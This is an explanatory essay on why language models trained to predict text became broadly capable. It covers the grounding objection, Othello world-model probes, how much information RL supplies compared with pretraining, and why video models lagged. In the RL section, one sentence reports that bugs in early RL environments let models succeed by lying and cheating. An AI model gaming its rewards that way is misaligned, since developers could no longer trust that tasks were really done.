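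A related argument may explain why larger models keep improving smoothly. Under a rule of thumb that Shannon used, now known as Zipf's law, the $n$th most common English word has a frequency of about $0.1/n$. The 90 words ranked 11 to 100 therefore make up about 23% of running text, and so do the 900 words ranked 101 to 1,000. Each rarer word makes up less of the text, but there are more of them, and the two effects cancel.

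Knowledge may be similar. A few rules of grammar each help with nearly every sentence, thousands of facts about countries and famous people each help now and then, and millions of details about chemistry or local football each help very rarely. If each of these layers improves prediction about as much in total as the one before, a larger network with more text can always improve by learning the next layer. This would fit the formula that *The Scaling Hypothesis* uses for GPT-3 and its smaller versions, in which the loss is proportional to $C^{-0.048}$, where $C$ is the amount of computation. Each tenfold increase in computation reduces the loss by about 10%.

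Word frequencies alone don't prove this. Tosses of thousands of differently weighted coins can have a similar spread of common and rare outcomes, but a network can learn nothing from them except the weight of each coin. The training task matters too. A network trained only to label nouns and verbs in the same internet text would soon have nothing left to learn, whereas one trained to predict the next token can use almost anything that helps it predict the text.

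### Reasoning in writing, and what writers leave out

People write down a lot of their reasoning to convince someone. A proof gives the steps from the assumptions to the conclusion, and a code comment describes what the next few lines are meant to do. In a Stack Overflow thread, one programmer may suggest a fix, another may object that it fails on an empty list, and the first may post a corrected version. The best prediction of that corrected version depends on both the mistake and the objection.

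Written steps also make hard answers easier to predict. A network that sees "17 × 24 =" has to predict 408 without written intermediate steps. If the text first shows that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, each of those results takes one small calculation, and the network then only has to add 340 and 68. A network does a roughly fixed amount of calculation per token, so spreading the working over more tokens lets it do more calculation before it reaches the answer.

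Writers leave out many steps, though. A published proof rarely includes the approaches that failed, and finished code doesn't show the debugging behind it. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, a 2025 essay in The Gradient, Benjamin Spiegel objects that models learn from the concepts people ended up with and not from the process of discovering them. That describes most books and articles fairly well, but it is less true of forums, where people often post their failed attempts because they need help. When the text skips steps, the network has to do them all within one prediction, use a result it memorized from other text, or guess.

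### The grounding objection

In *Climbing towards NLU*, the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argue that no amount of text can teach a system what words mean. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$, which pairs expressions $E$ with the communicative intents $I$ behind them. Understanding an expression means recovering its intent, which concerns something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. Bender and Koller conclude that a system that sees only expressions can't learn the relation, because it has just one side of each pair.

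In Bender and Koller's best-known illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and, although it knows no English, learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place, and it handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!" without being found out, because B used to reply to similar messages that way. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help. The octopus can't give useful advice because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with any object. GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it A's question.

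The argument that text alone cannot teach meaning combines a definition with a forecast. If meaning requires a link to things outside language, a system trained only on text lacks it by definition, and no test result could show otherwise. The forecast is that such a system will eventually misuse language, because people keep saying new things and the system would have to memorise endless replies. Later evidence counts against this forecast. GPT-3 could use a made-up word correctly after one definition, and today's models write and repair programs that nobody had written before. But today's models are an imperfect test, because many have also learned from images and from running code.

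The octopus also had much less to learn from than GPT-3. It overheard two people who could take their surroundings for granted, whereas the internet has survival guides, physics textbooks and arguments about what to do when a bear charges. Bender and Koller reply that the quantity of text makes no difference to their principle. But they accept that a system could conceivably learn what Java programs do from unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input, if its developer has equipped it to recognise a test. That condition seems too strict, since nobody has to tell networks trained on code which lines are tests.

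Spiegel, by contrast, argues in The Gradient that models may produce the right sentences for the wrong reasons. "The fridge is in the apple" is grammatical, but people reject it because they know how big fridges and apples are. A system without that knowledge could learn a special grammar rule for each pair of nouns, allowing apples in fridges but not fridges in apples. With enough text, it would seem to understand sizes when it had learned only which words go where. Spiegel thinks language models work largely like this, and that training will favour such rules whenever they are easier to learn than a model of the world.

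The compression argument gives a partial answer. Ten thousand kinds of object form about 100 million ordered pairs, few of which ever appear in a sentence. Storing a rough size for each object takes only 10,000 numbers and also covers the pairs nobody has written about, so a network with limited space should learn sizes rather than a rule for each pair. It would still never have seen a fridge, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a well-organised table of sizes counts as knowing what "big" means. Spiegel's point is stronger for tasks such as sweeping a floor, where much of the necessary knowledge is never written down.

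### What Hassabis misjudged

Hassabis held a version of the grounding objection for years, and it was one reason DeepMind pursued simulated worlds. He now says he was wrong about two things, one of which was grounding. Companies hire people to test language models and rate their answers, and because those people have experienced the world, he says the models "learn from us how to be grounded".

That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3 was already broadly competent after pretraining alone. But much the same reasoning applies to the training text. The people who wrote it had picked up glasses and dropped them, and their writing reflects what happened. From recipes, accident reports and complaints about deliveries, a network can learn that glasses are light enough to lift and likely to break, though not what lifting one feels like. The text also includes mistakes, lies and novels,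 and the network can't check any of it against the world. To predict all of it, the network has to infer from the text whether a passage is a news report or a fantasy story.

Hassabis says he also overestimated the variety of human behaviour. He would once have put the number of possible behaviours at something like $10^{50}$ bits of information, but now puts it at around ten trillion ($10^{13}$), because about fourteen trillion words seem to capture most of what people do. The success of language models supports a weaker conclusion, that human behaviour may be enormously varied and still follow patterns that ten trillion or so words are enough to teach. A sentence with 20 words and 10 reasonable choices for each could take $10^{20}$ forms, far more than the internet contains, yet models handle new sentences without difficulty.

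### Looking for world models inside the network

Researchers can also test these claims by looking inside a network. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-type network on 20 million randomly generated games of Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. Each game was written as a list of moves such as "C5, D6". The training data included neither the board nor the rules. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. The researchers also trained a network without any of the games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, which removed a quarter of all games. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time on the full range of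 games, including the omitted ones, which it couldn't have memorised.

To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers trained probes, small programs that try to read a given fact from a network's internal activity. The best probe got the state of a square wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for the same method on an untrained network. The researchers then changed the internal activity so that the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc. If the network uses this record of the board, its predicted moves should change to fit the altered position, and they did. The average number of wrong moves per position, judged by the altered board, fell from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked even for positions that can't occur in a real game.

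Later work supported the result. The original probes had to be fairly complex, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a simple linear probe works if it classifies discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello moves and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

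Othello is an easy case for learning about a world from symbols, as The Gradient points out, because the list of moves determines the whole board. A description of a kitchen, by contrast, leaves out almost everything in it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) also argue in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that a network may represent the board without relying on that representation for new tasks. They retrained Othello networks on small tasks whose answers depended only on the position, then checked how the networks generalised. The networks tended to treat positions with the same legal moves alike, even when the discs were different.

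The same researchers trained a network on the coordinates of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits accurately, including in systems that weren't in its training data. When they retrained it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the sample of data. Good prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that a network has learned the underlying principle. The experiment also suggests an advantage of training on internet text, which contains Newton's law along with thousands of explanations and worked examples. A network trained only on coordinates would have to discover the law itself.

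*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) tested whether models trained on ordinary text represent where places are. The researchers gave Llama 2 the names of 39,585 places around the world and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the model's internal activity. For places the probes had not seen, the largest model's activity explained 91% of the variation in location. It also explained 84% of the variation in when historical figures died, but only 36% of the variation in location among places within New York City, most of them obscure. When the researchers left a whole country out of the probes' training, predictions for its places became much worse, though still far better than chance. The probes tended to put those places in the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot.

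*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. Neighbouring towns share a language, a climate and a history, so similar words appear around their names. Barenholtz repeated the test using static word vectors instead of a language model. These vectors are lists of numbers that summarise which words appear near a given word, and they explained 50% to 59% of the variation in location and 42% to 57% of the variation in year of death. Vectors for individual Wikipedia articles did better, and matched the smallest Llama 2 on year of death. The language models were better mainly at choosing the right country or century, and neither method was good at ordering items within one.

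The result weakens the maps as evidence that a language model builds an internal model of geography, but it strengthens the case that text contains much more than grammar. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows that even simple methods find a map because how often two place names appear together depends mainly on how far apart the places are. Millions of people have recorded a rough map of the world in their choice of words without meaning to. Text contains similar patterns for calendars and historical periods.

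It is harder to tell whether models use what they represent. The Othello experiment showed that its network did, because changing the network's internal record changed its moves, but a probe that only reads locations can't show this. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) studied models whose prompts contained an unfamiliar structure. The models' internal activity came to reflect the structure, but openly available models had trouble using it to predict the next token or solve related tasks. The strongest reasoning models did better, though still imperfectly. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that a few worked examples in the prompt can get models to use such representations.

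## Why is prediction a cheaper way to learn than trial and error?

Text contains facts and reasoning as well as grammar, but that would have been little use if learning them had taken too much computation. The main alternative to prediction was reinforcement learning (RL), or trial and error with rewards. Suppose a developer wants a model to fix faulty programs. With prediction, the model trains on a 2,000-token forum answer in which a programmer explains a fix. With RL, the model writes its own 2,000-token answer, a computer runs the revised program, and training adjusts the model's weights based on whether it works.

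### What known text saves

The forum answer supplies a correction at every token. An RL attempt gets one verdict for all 2,000 tokens, and the training software has to spread it over them somehow. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on the model of that name, describes a simple rule. The model makes a group of attempts at the same question, and each attempt gets a score that compares its reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

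$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes every token of an attempt more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative. When 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If a correct attempt began with a mistake, training makes that mistake more likely too, and it takes many attempts for such errors to average out.

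Known text also lets the computer work on all 2,000 positions at once. A model that is writing its own answer can't choose token 500 until it has chosen token 499. In the forum answer, token 499 is already there, so the software can feed in the whole passage, hide from each position the tokens that come after it, and calculate all 2,000 predictions in a single pass. The single pass also means fewer fetches of the network's weights from the chip's memory, which often take longer than the arithmetic. One fetch serves every position in a known text, whereas a model that is writing needs the weights again for each new token. Developers can share each fetch among many attempts by generating them side by side, but long attempts still take much more computing time to write than to read, as the AI researcher Beren Millidge notes in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*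 (2026).

Finally, the forum answer is only a file, so nobody has to build or run an environment for it. For RL, somebody has to collect faulty programs, write tests that show whether a repair works, and run those tests on every attempt. Mistakes in the tests can also do damage. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes mentions in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that bugs in early RL environments let models succeed by lying and cheating. An environment can still take less work where little useful text exists, because writing a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem is much easier than writing out every step of the solution.

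### Bits per attempt and bits per token

Bits can measure what a verdict teaches as well as what a token teaches. An attempt that succeeds with probability $p$ yields on average at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which is the average surprise of the verdict. If the model succeeds half the time, each verdict carries 1 bit, the most that a pass-or-fail test can give. If it succeeds 1% of the time, a success has a surprise of 6.6 bits, but 99 verdicts in 100 are failures with a surprise of about 0.014 bits each, and the average is 0.08. The length of the attempt doesn't appear in the formula, so a verdict on 100,000 tokens of work is worth no more than a verdict on one.

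In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much information a model gets from predicting each token. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 entries carries at most about 16 bits. That falls to about 11 once the model knows how common each token is, and to about 3 for most of training, when the model can already predict much of what comes next. The last figure is consistent with Llama 2's compression of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, or about 2.8 bits per token. Ord estimates that an attempt at a hard reasoning problem takes more than 10,000 tokens. Predicting 10,000 tokens would yield about 30,000 bits, at 3 bits each.

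| Success rate | Most bits from one attempt | Ratio to 10,000 predicted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 to 30,000 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 1 to 64,000 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 1 to 370,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 1 to 2.6 million |

For agents that carry out long software tasks, Ord assumes about a million tokens per attempt, which makes each of these ratios a hundred times larger. A developer can raise the limit by giving partial credit, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits that way.

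The difference is greatest for an untrained network. Suppose it has to complete "The ferry crossed the" and gives each of 50,000 tokens the same probability. Training on the text shows it the right answer, "river", which provides 15.6 bits of information. With trial and error, it would guess a token such as "parsnip" and almost always learn only that the guess was wrong. Each guess would provide about 0.0003 bits on average, and the network would need an average of 50,000 guesses to hit "river" once. The chance of guessing a particular ten-token sentence is about one in $10^{47}$.

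DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained by applying RL directly to a base model, shows how little information an RL run can involve. The model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Each verdict on an answer provided at most one bit, so the verdicts totaled less than a megabyte. A further reward for correct formatting could at most have doubled this. The base model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which at 3 bits each is about 5.5 terabytes, roughly 8 million times as much information as the verdicts provided. Yet the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during RL.

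### Why raw bits overstate the difference

A gain that large from less than a megabyte of verdicts suggests that the bits in text and the bits in rewards are not equally useful. Some of the surprise in text is useless for learning. A random ten-digit order number in an email has 33 bits of surprise, but knowing it doesn't help predict any other email. Other details can be learned but rarely matter. Ord's example is the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. His figures are also upper limits on what a model could learn, and in real training it may learn much less.

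Millidge argues that RL works because the few bits it provides are all about what the developer wants. A verdict on a repaired program concerns only whether the repair works, while most of the corrections a model gets from predicting a forum answer concern the programmer's choice of words. A small amount of relevant information can have a large effect on a network that already knows a lot. Picking the best of 1,000 approaches a model already knows takes only about 10 bits, although writing out any one of them might take thousands of tokens.

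As evidence, Millidge points to a method that repeatedly trains a model, by ordinary prediction, on its own successful attempts. The model gets a correction at every token, so by bit count alone it should learn much faster than with RL, but in practice the method works less well. Millidge thinks most of those corrections teach the model to reproduce incidental wording. Another possible reason is that the method discards failed attempts, while RL learns from them too. Millidge calls the whole account speculative, though the low information content of RL does show up in practice. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a guide to a widely used training library, advises developers that a small set of extra weights is usually enough for RL, because each attempt supplies only about one bit.

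Raw bits are a better guide to the breadth of what a model learns. Text that is noise to someone who wants a model to repair programs may be what another user needs. Pretraining covered subjects that nobody was aiming at, and Ord's examples include fashion advice and the politics of the Ming dynasty. He suggests that the low yield of RL limits how many subjects a model learns more than how well it learns the ones it trains on. If so, a developer needed most of the bits in internet text to build general competence, but could have built one excellent skill without them.

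### How text prediction turns observation into behaviour

Text prediction has another advantage that counting bits doesn't capture. Byrnes points out that a network trained on text observes and produces the same kind of thing. If the next letter in the text is "a", training makes the network more likely to output "a" in that situation. People can't learn a physical skill so directly. Someone watching a skateboarder sees a body move, but not the commands they would have to send to their own muscles to skate. They also have to want to skate. Byrnes argues that human imitation depends on reward, because people copy those they admire and avoid copying those they despise. A base model, by contrast, continues a text roughly as its author would have, whoever the author was.

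Programmers learned from years of their own failures that it helps to restate a problem, try the simplest case first, and go back when a guess turns out to be wrong. Their writing shows these habits, so a model that predicts the next word of it well can produce the same steps without having to discover them by trial and error.

The same directness means a base model copies faults along with skills. A writer who cites a book usually has a real one in mind, but a base model may produce a plausible title that doesn't exist. The method also works only where the action is itself text, such as an essay, a program or a typed command.

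### Does capability still come mostly from imitation?

Byrnes argued in July 2026 that the leading models still owe most of their abilities to human text, even after a great deal of RL. He counts both pretraining and training on worked examples as imitative learning, and estimates that if RL used half of all the training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information. That is about one bit for every 3,000 tokens, which is more than Ord's figures suggest. Byrnes adds that RL would then account for about 0.01% of the changes to the weights, unless imitative learning and RL used very different learning rates. This inference is weaker, because a single verdict on an attempt changes the probability of every token in it, so one bit can change the weights a lot.

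Byrnes also cites the reasoning that models write before they answer as evidence of imitation. RL usually rewards only the final answer, so it does nothing to keep the reasoning readable. A model that had learned nearly everything through RL might by now reason in strings of unrelated tokens, but current models mostly write odd yet recognisable English. DeepSeek's experience fits this argument. R1-Zero's reasoning mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language when it developed R1, which slightly lowered the model's performance. But readable reasoning is only modest evidence of imitation, because people often express new ideas in familiar words and a developer can reward readability, as DeepSeek did.

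*Foom & Doom 2* illustrates the advantage of prediction with the probability that a model answers a difficult proof question correctly. An untrained network might do so with probability $10^{-50}$. Pretraining might raise this to 0.1%, training on human or AI preferences to 1%, and RL with verifiable rewards to 30%. Each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, so pretraining contributes about 156 bits and the later stages together about 8. Byrnes says the numbers are partly made up and puts pretraining's share at 99%, but these figures give 95%.

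This way of counting gives most of the credit to whatever training comes first. Nearly all random strings of tokens are gibberish, so a network that had learned only to write grammatical English would probably have gained most of the 156 bits and still be unable to prove anything. The last few bits can also matter more to a user than all the others. A program that works once in a thousand attempts usually isn't useful, but it can be, with some checking, if it works 30% of the time. Byrnes accepts this and says that RL contributes a great deal in practice, but his claim is about where most of the knowledge and skill came from.

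Readers of Byrnes's argument asked why companies would spend so much on RL if it teaches so little. Byrnes mentions a guess that RL takes about 20% of training compute. A sensible company divides its budget according to what the next dollar buys, which can be very different from what the average dollar bought. Pretraining has strongly diminishing returns. In the formula for GPT-3's loss, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 10%, so moving a fifth of the compute from pretraining to RL would raise the loss by only about 1%. A company could easily accept that in exchange for a model that solves many more problems on the first try. Companies can also get many of the benefits of RL much more cheaply by training a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, but the company with the strongest model has none to imitate and has to pay for RL.

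### Does RL add anything new?

A base model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries already contains the solution in some sense, and RL may only make it appear more often. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. For Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model with seven billion weights, RL raised the success rate with a single attempt from 10.2% to 28.3% on competition problems it had not trained on, but lowered the rate with 256 attempts from 69.1% to 63.9%. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once, and a version trained with RL solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

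Lucky guesses could explain part of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and the model had up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, enough for a random guesser to get more than half of them right at least once. The researchers removed problems that the model could guess without reasoning, then read its correct solutions to the hardest that remained. The base model had answered seven of these correctly at least once. One case was ambiguous, and five of the other six had at least one solution with valid reasoning. The pattern was similar in programming, where guessing is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

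One explanation for the loss is that RL can't reinforce a solution the model never samples. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the loss is concentrated on problems the base model rarely solves. A solution that turns up once in 200 attempts appears in only about 8% of groups of 16 attempts. In the other groups, training does nothing to preserve it, while RL on other problems makes the model's answers less varied.

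Imitation did extend the range of problems a model could solve. Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and it solved more problems than its base model however many attempts each was given.

The changes RL makes can be very sparse. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a model with four billion weights whose single-attempt score on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with RL. They then had the base model write the solutions, but used the RL model's top choice of token wherever the two models disagreed. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised the base model's score to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the improvement from RL. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the RL model's usual opening, raised its score to 13.2%, about a third of the improvement.

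The base model could therefore write nearly all of a good solution once something else made a few decisions for it. Those decisions weren't simple, since neither fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" nor the base model's own first choice at the same points reproduced the benefit. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the RL model 61.4%, so Zhang and colleagues kept much of the base model's variety and most of the gain from RL.

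Other researchers think that RL can teach new reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero learned to check its work and look for alternative approaches without any examples, and that it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. Yue and colleagues found similar reflection in the output of base models, which suggests that RL made an existing behavior more common. *ProRL*, a 2025 study from Nvidia, makes the stronger claim that longer RL training on unfamiliar kinds of task let models solve problems that the base model never solved, however many attempts it had.

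Byrnes is not convinced that such results show new reasoning. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, and the base model gets each step right 10% of the time. Its chance of solving the whole problem is $10^{-20}$, so nobody will ever see it succeed. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time without learning any step it couldn't already take. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition, and someone who needs the finished solution would probably say it does.

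These studies used fairly small open models, and none tested the systems that have since solved open problems in mathematics. They are good evidence that RL often works by selecting among things a base model can already do, but they don't establish a limit on what more RL could achieve.

### Making success likely enough to reward

RL can't begin without some successes. If every attempt in a group fails, all the rewards equal the average, every score is zero, and the question has no effect on the weights, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out. R1-Zero's base model had an average score of 15.6% on the AIME. On a problem with that success rate, a group of 16 attempts includes at least one success 93% of the time. At a success rate of 1% the figure is 15%, and at 0.1% it is under 2%. An untrained network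 with a success rate of $10^{-50}$ would never receive a reward. (AlphaZero could start from nothing because it played against itself, and one side usually wins.)

Pretraining raised the success rate by making most of a model's attempts sensible. A base model that tries to repair a program writes in the right programming language, uses functions that exist, and can partly infer what the program is for, so RL only has to teach it which plausible repairs tend to work. Millidge makes a similar comparison with older RL systems, which had to learn everything from rewards, including how to interpret the screen. Relying on pretraining can also limit RL. Yue and colleagues suggest that attempts very different from a base model's usual outputs are mostly nonsense and earn no reward, so training keeps pushing the model back towards what it already does.

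Developers now deliberately prepare models for RL in a stage called mid-training. The model predicts text that resembles the RL tasks, such as records of an agent using software, because ordinary web pages contain little text of this kind. Rewards are especially rare in subjects and styles of reasoning that a model has not seen, according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Even a small amount of imitation can help. For each of five open models, Cai and colleagues found problems that the model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on worked solutions to 20 such problems and then ran RL. The share of problems that the models could solve within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points. With ordinary RL alone, it fell by half a point.

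## Why did video not produce general competence first?

Imitation needs a record of people doing things, and video is in some ways a fuller record than text. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that video could serve as a new language for decision-making because, like text, it is plentiful on the internet and a network can learn from it without human labels, predicting the next frame much as it predicts the next token. Video also shows things that are hard to put into words, such as how a wet towel hangs over a chair. Yet by 2024 language models had already had a large effect on the world, while video generation had found little use outside entertainment.

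Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at Berkeley and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Patel in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* that researchers had the idea of building intelligent systems by predicting video even before they thought of doing it with text.

### LeCun's four-year-old

The best-known argument for video comes from Yann LeCun, who left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs in Paris, according to Fortune (2026). He compares the text that a language model trains on with what a child has seen by the age of four. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, a set of study notes, copies out the arithmetic of an early version. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye is connected to the brain by about a million nerve fibres, and each fibre carries about 10 bytes a second:

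$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \text{ s} \times 2 \times 10^6 \text{ fibres} \times 10 \text{ bytes/s} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes.}$$

The largest language models had trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens, or $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes at 2 bytes per token, so the child had taken in over 50 times as much data. In a newer version of the comparison, reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, the child's data and the text of the whole internet each come to about $10^{14}$ bytes. The child's figure is about a tenth of the earlier one, which would fit a rate of 1 byte per fibre per second. The text figure is closer to the size of a large training set than to that of the whole internet. At four bytes per token it is 25 trillion tokens, and Epoch's estimate for the indexed web is about 20 times that.

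LeCun thinks text is too scarce, and carries too little information per second, to teach a system how the world works. His conclusion doesn't depend on the exact ratio. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a May 2025 interview in which he said nobody will reach human-level AI just by scaling up language models.

But raw bytes are a poor measure of what a learner gets. People who are blind from birth receive none of the bytes in LeCun's calculation, and they still learn to talk, plan and reason. Video models have also trained on far more hours of video than a young child spends awake. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that LeCun helped build at Meta, trained on over a million hours of video, more than 60 times the waking life of a four-year-old. Nvidia trained Cosmos, a video generator, on 20 million hours. Neither model has anything like a four-year-old's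 general competence. LeCun could reply that children get a sharper picture, and that they move around and see the results of what they do. That is plausible, but it would mean the models lack something other than more hours of video.

### What the extra bytes contain

Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) provides a way to estimate how much of the data is repetition. The OpenAI team trained GPT-type networks on images, video and mathematics problems, and compared the results with GPT-3's on text. For video, an encoder turned each frame, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, into 256 tokens, and the network predicted the tokens of 16 consecutive frames.

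According to the researchers' fitted curves, the lowest loss any network could reach was about 5.8 bits per token for single images and 1.5 bits for video with the same encoding. The comparison is rough because the images and videos came from different collections, but about three-quarters of the unpredictability seems to disappear when frames come in sequence.

LeCun accepts that video is more redundant than text, but argues that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. He is right that a network can't learn to predict data whose parts are unrelated. Video also has a lot of information left after the repetition is removed. At 24 frames per second, 1.5 bits per token comes to about 9,000 bits for each second of thumbnail-sized video. A second of speech contains about three tokens of text, or perhaps 10 bits.

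Many of those 9,000 bits describe details that people don't care about. Levine asks Patel to imagine a camera pointing out of the window at people, cars, water and clouds. A network could get better at predicting the scene by learning how pedestrians behave in crowds, but it could also use all its capacity on the movement of the clouds. Much of the rest is chance, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree. Someone describing the same street in writing might mention only the man running for a bus. Levine says text has "already been abstracted" into the parts that people care about. The Decoder reports that researchers at Meta and New York University call text a lossy compression of reality, which they consider a limitation. But this was also a great help to networks with limited resources, because they didn't have to predict what writers left out.

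Henighan and colleagues' formula shows how much of the loss goes on unpredictable detail. For a video network with $N$ weights, the loss in nats per token is

$$L(N) = 1.01 + \left(\frac{N}{3.7\times10^{4}}\right)^{-0.24}.$$

The constant estimates the loss that no network could remove, and the second term is the part a larger network could reduce. For a network with a billion weights, the second term is only 0.09, so about 92% of the loss is unavoidable. Making the network ten times larger would lower the loss by only about 3%. The formula for text has no constant, and the same increase in size lowers the loss by about 15%. Text must have some unavoidable loss too, but even the largest language models of 2020 were too far from it for anyone to estimate it.

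What a network has left to learn can be useful even if learning it barely lowers the loss. When the researchers retrained their image networks to classify photographs, larger networks kept getting better at classification even after their loss on predicting images had almost stopped falling. Text has the same problem in a milder form. The murderer's name in a detective story, for example, makes up only a few of the story's tokens. In video, the useful part is spread among far more tokens.

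Each of those tokens takes computation to process. A second of thumbnail video at 24 frames per second has 6,144 tokens, as many as about 250 sentences. GPT-3's entire training budget of 300 billion tokens would have covered about 13,600 hours of it, less time than the four-year-old in LeCun's example has been awake. Henighan and colleagues estimated that a network would need about $10^{13}$ weights, over 50 times as many as GPT-3, to predict the last frame of one of their short clips almost perfectly.

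Encoders have improved since, but training on longer, higher-resolution video still takes a lot of computation. Assran and colleagues calculated that training their largest network entirely on 16-second clips at 384 by 384 pixels would take a single graphics chip about 60 years. They cut that time roughly eightfold by using shorter, lower-resolution clips for most of the training.

### The missing actions

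A video of a skateboarder doesn't include the commands sent to the muscles, and a recording of a computer game doesn't include the keys the player pressed. Researchers call a record of what the agent did at each moment an action label. Text doesn't need separate action labels because the words are the actions.

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) tried to recover the missing action labels for videos of Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things. They paid people to play while software recorded their keyboard and mouse, then trained a network to work out the action at each moment from the frames before and after it. The later frames make this fairly easy, since a menu that opens in the next frame shows that the player has just pressed the menu key. After training on 1,962 hours of labelled play, the network correctly identified 90.6%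 of key presses in recordings it hadn't seen. Later tests suggested that 100 hours would have been about enough.

This network labelled about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video from the internet, and a second network learned to predict each action from past frames alone. This training was much like next-token prediction, with key presses and mouse movements in place of words. The second network learned to chop down trees, swim, hunt animals and make wooden planks, the first ingredient of simple tools. But it was far less skilled than the paid players, making 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play compared with their 5.44.

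Imitation was still a valuable starting point for RL. A network that started from random weights earned almost no reward, because even collecting one log takes about 60 attack commands in a row. The researchers fine-tuned the imitating network on videos of the early game, then trained it with RL over about 1.3 million ten-minute games. It made a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes, in 2.5% of games. People given the same goal made one in 12%.

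The method worked because everyone who plays Minecraft on a computer uses the same small set of controls, so labels from a few players could make everyone else's videos usable for training. The researchers estimated that enough labels would cost about $2,000. People in cooking videos aren't using a shared set of controls, which is one reason it is hard to train robots on video. The Minecraft network also had no good way to take instructions, because its only input was past frames. Adding captions of what players were saying made it slightly steerable. A language model can take instructions as text, the same form as its training data.

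### Does a text model copy the results of thought?

In *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), Levine explains the success of text differently. He suggests that language models acquire their abilities by observing the human mind and copying what it does, which he calls an "incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". Language models learn by a simple method, and their abilities resemble those of the human mind. If this were because the mind learns by a similar method, a network that predicts video should also do well, since people learn so much by watching the world.

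A text model that predicts a forum post about a slipping bicycle chain can copy the writer's diagnosis, but a video model is given footage of the chain slipping and has to infer the cause. People can do that because they have a way of learning from experience. Levine argues that language models could be built without working out how people learn this way.

If video models are behind mainly because each second of video takes a lot of computing to process and is full of chance detail, cheaper computing should let them catch up. If Levine is right, they will also need a better learning method.

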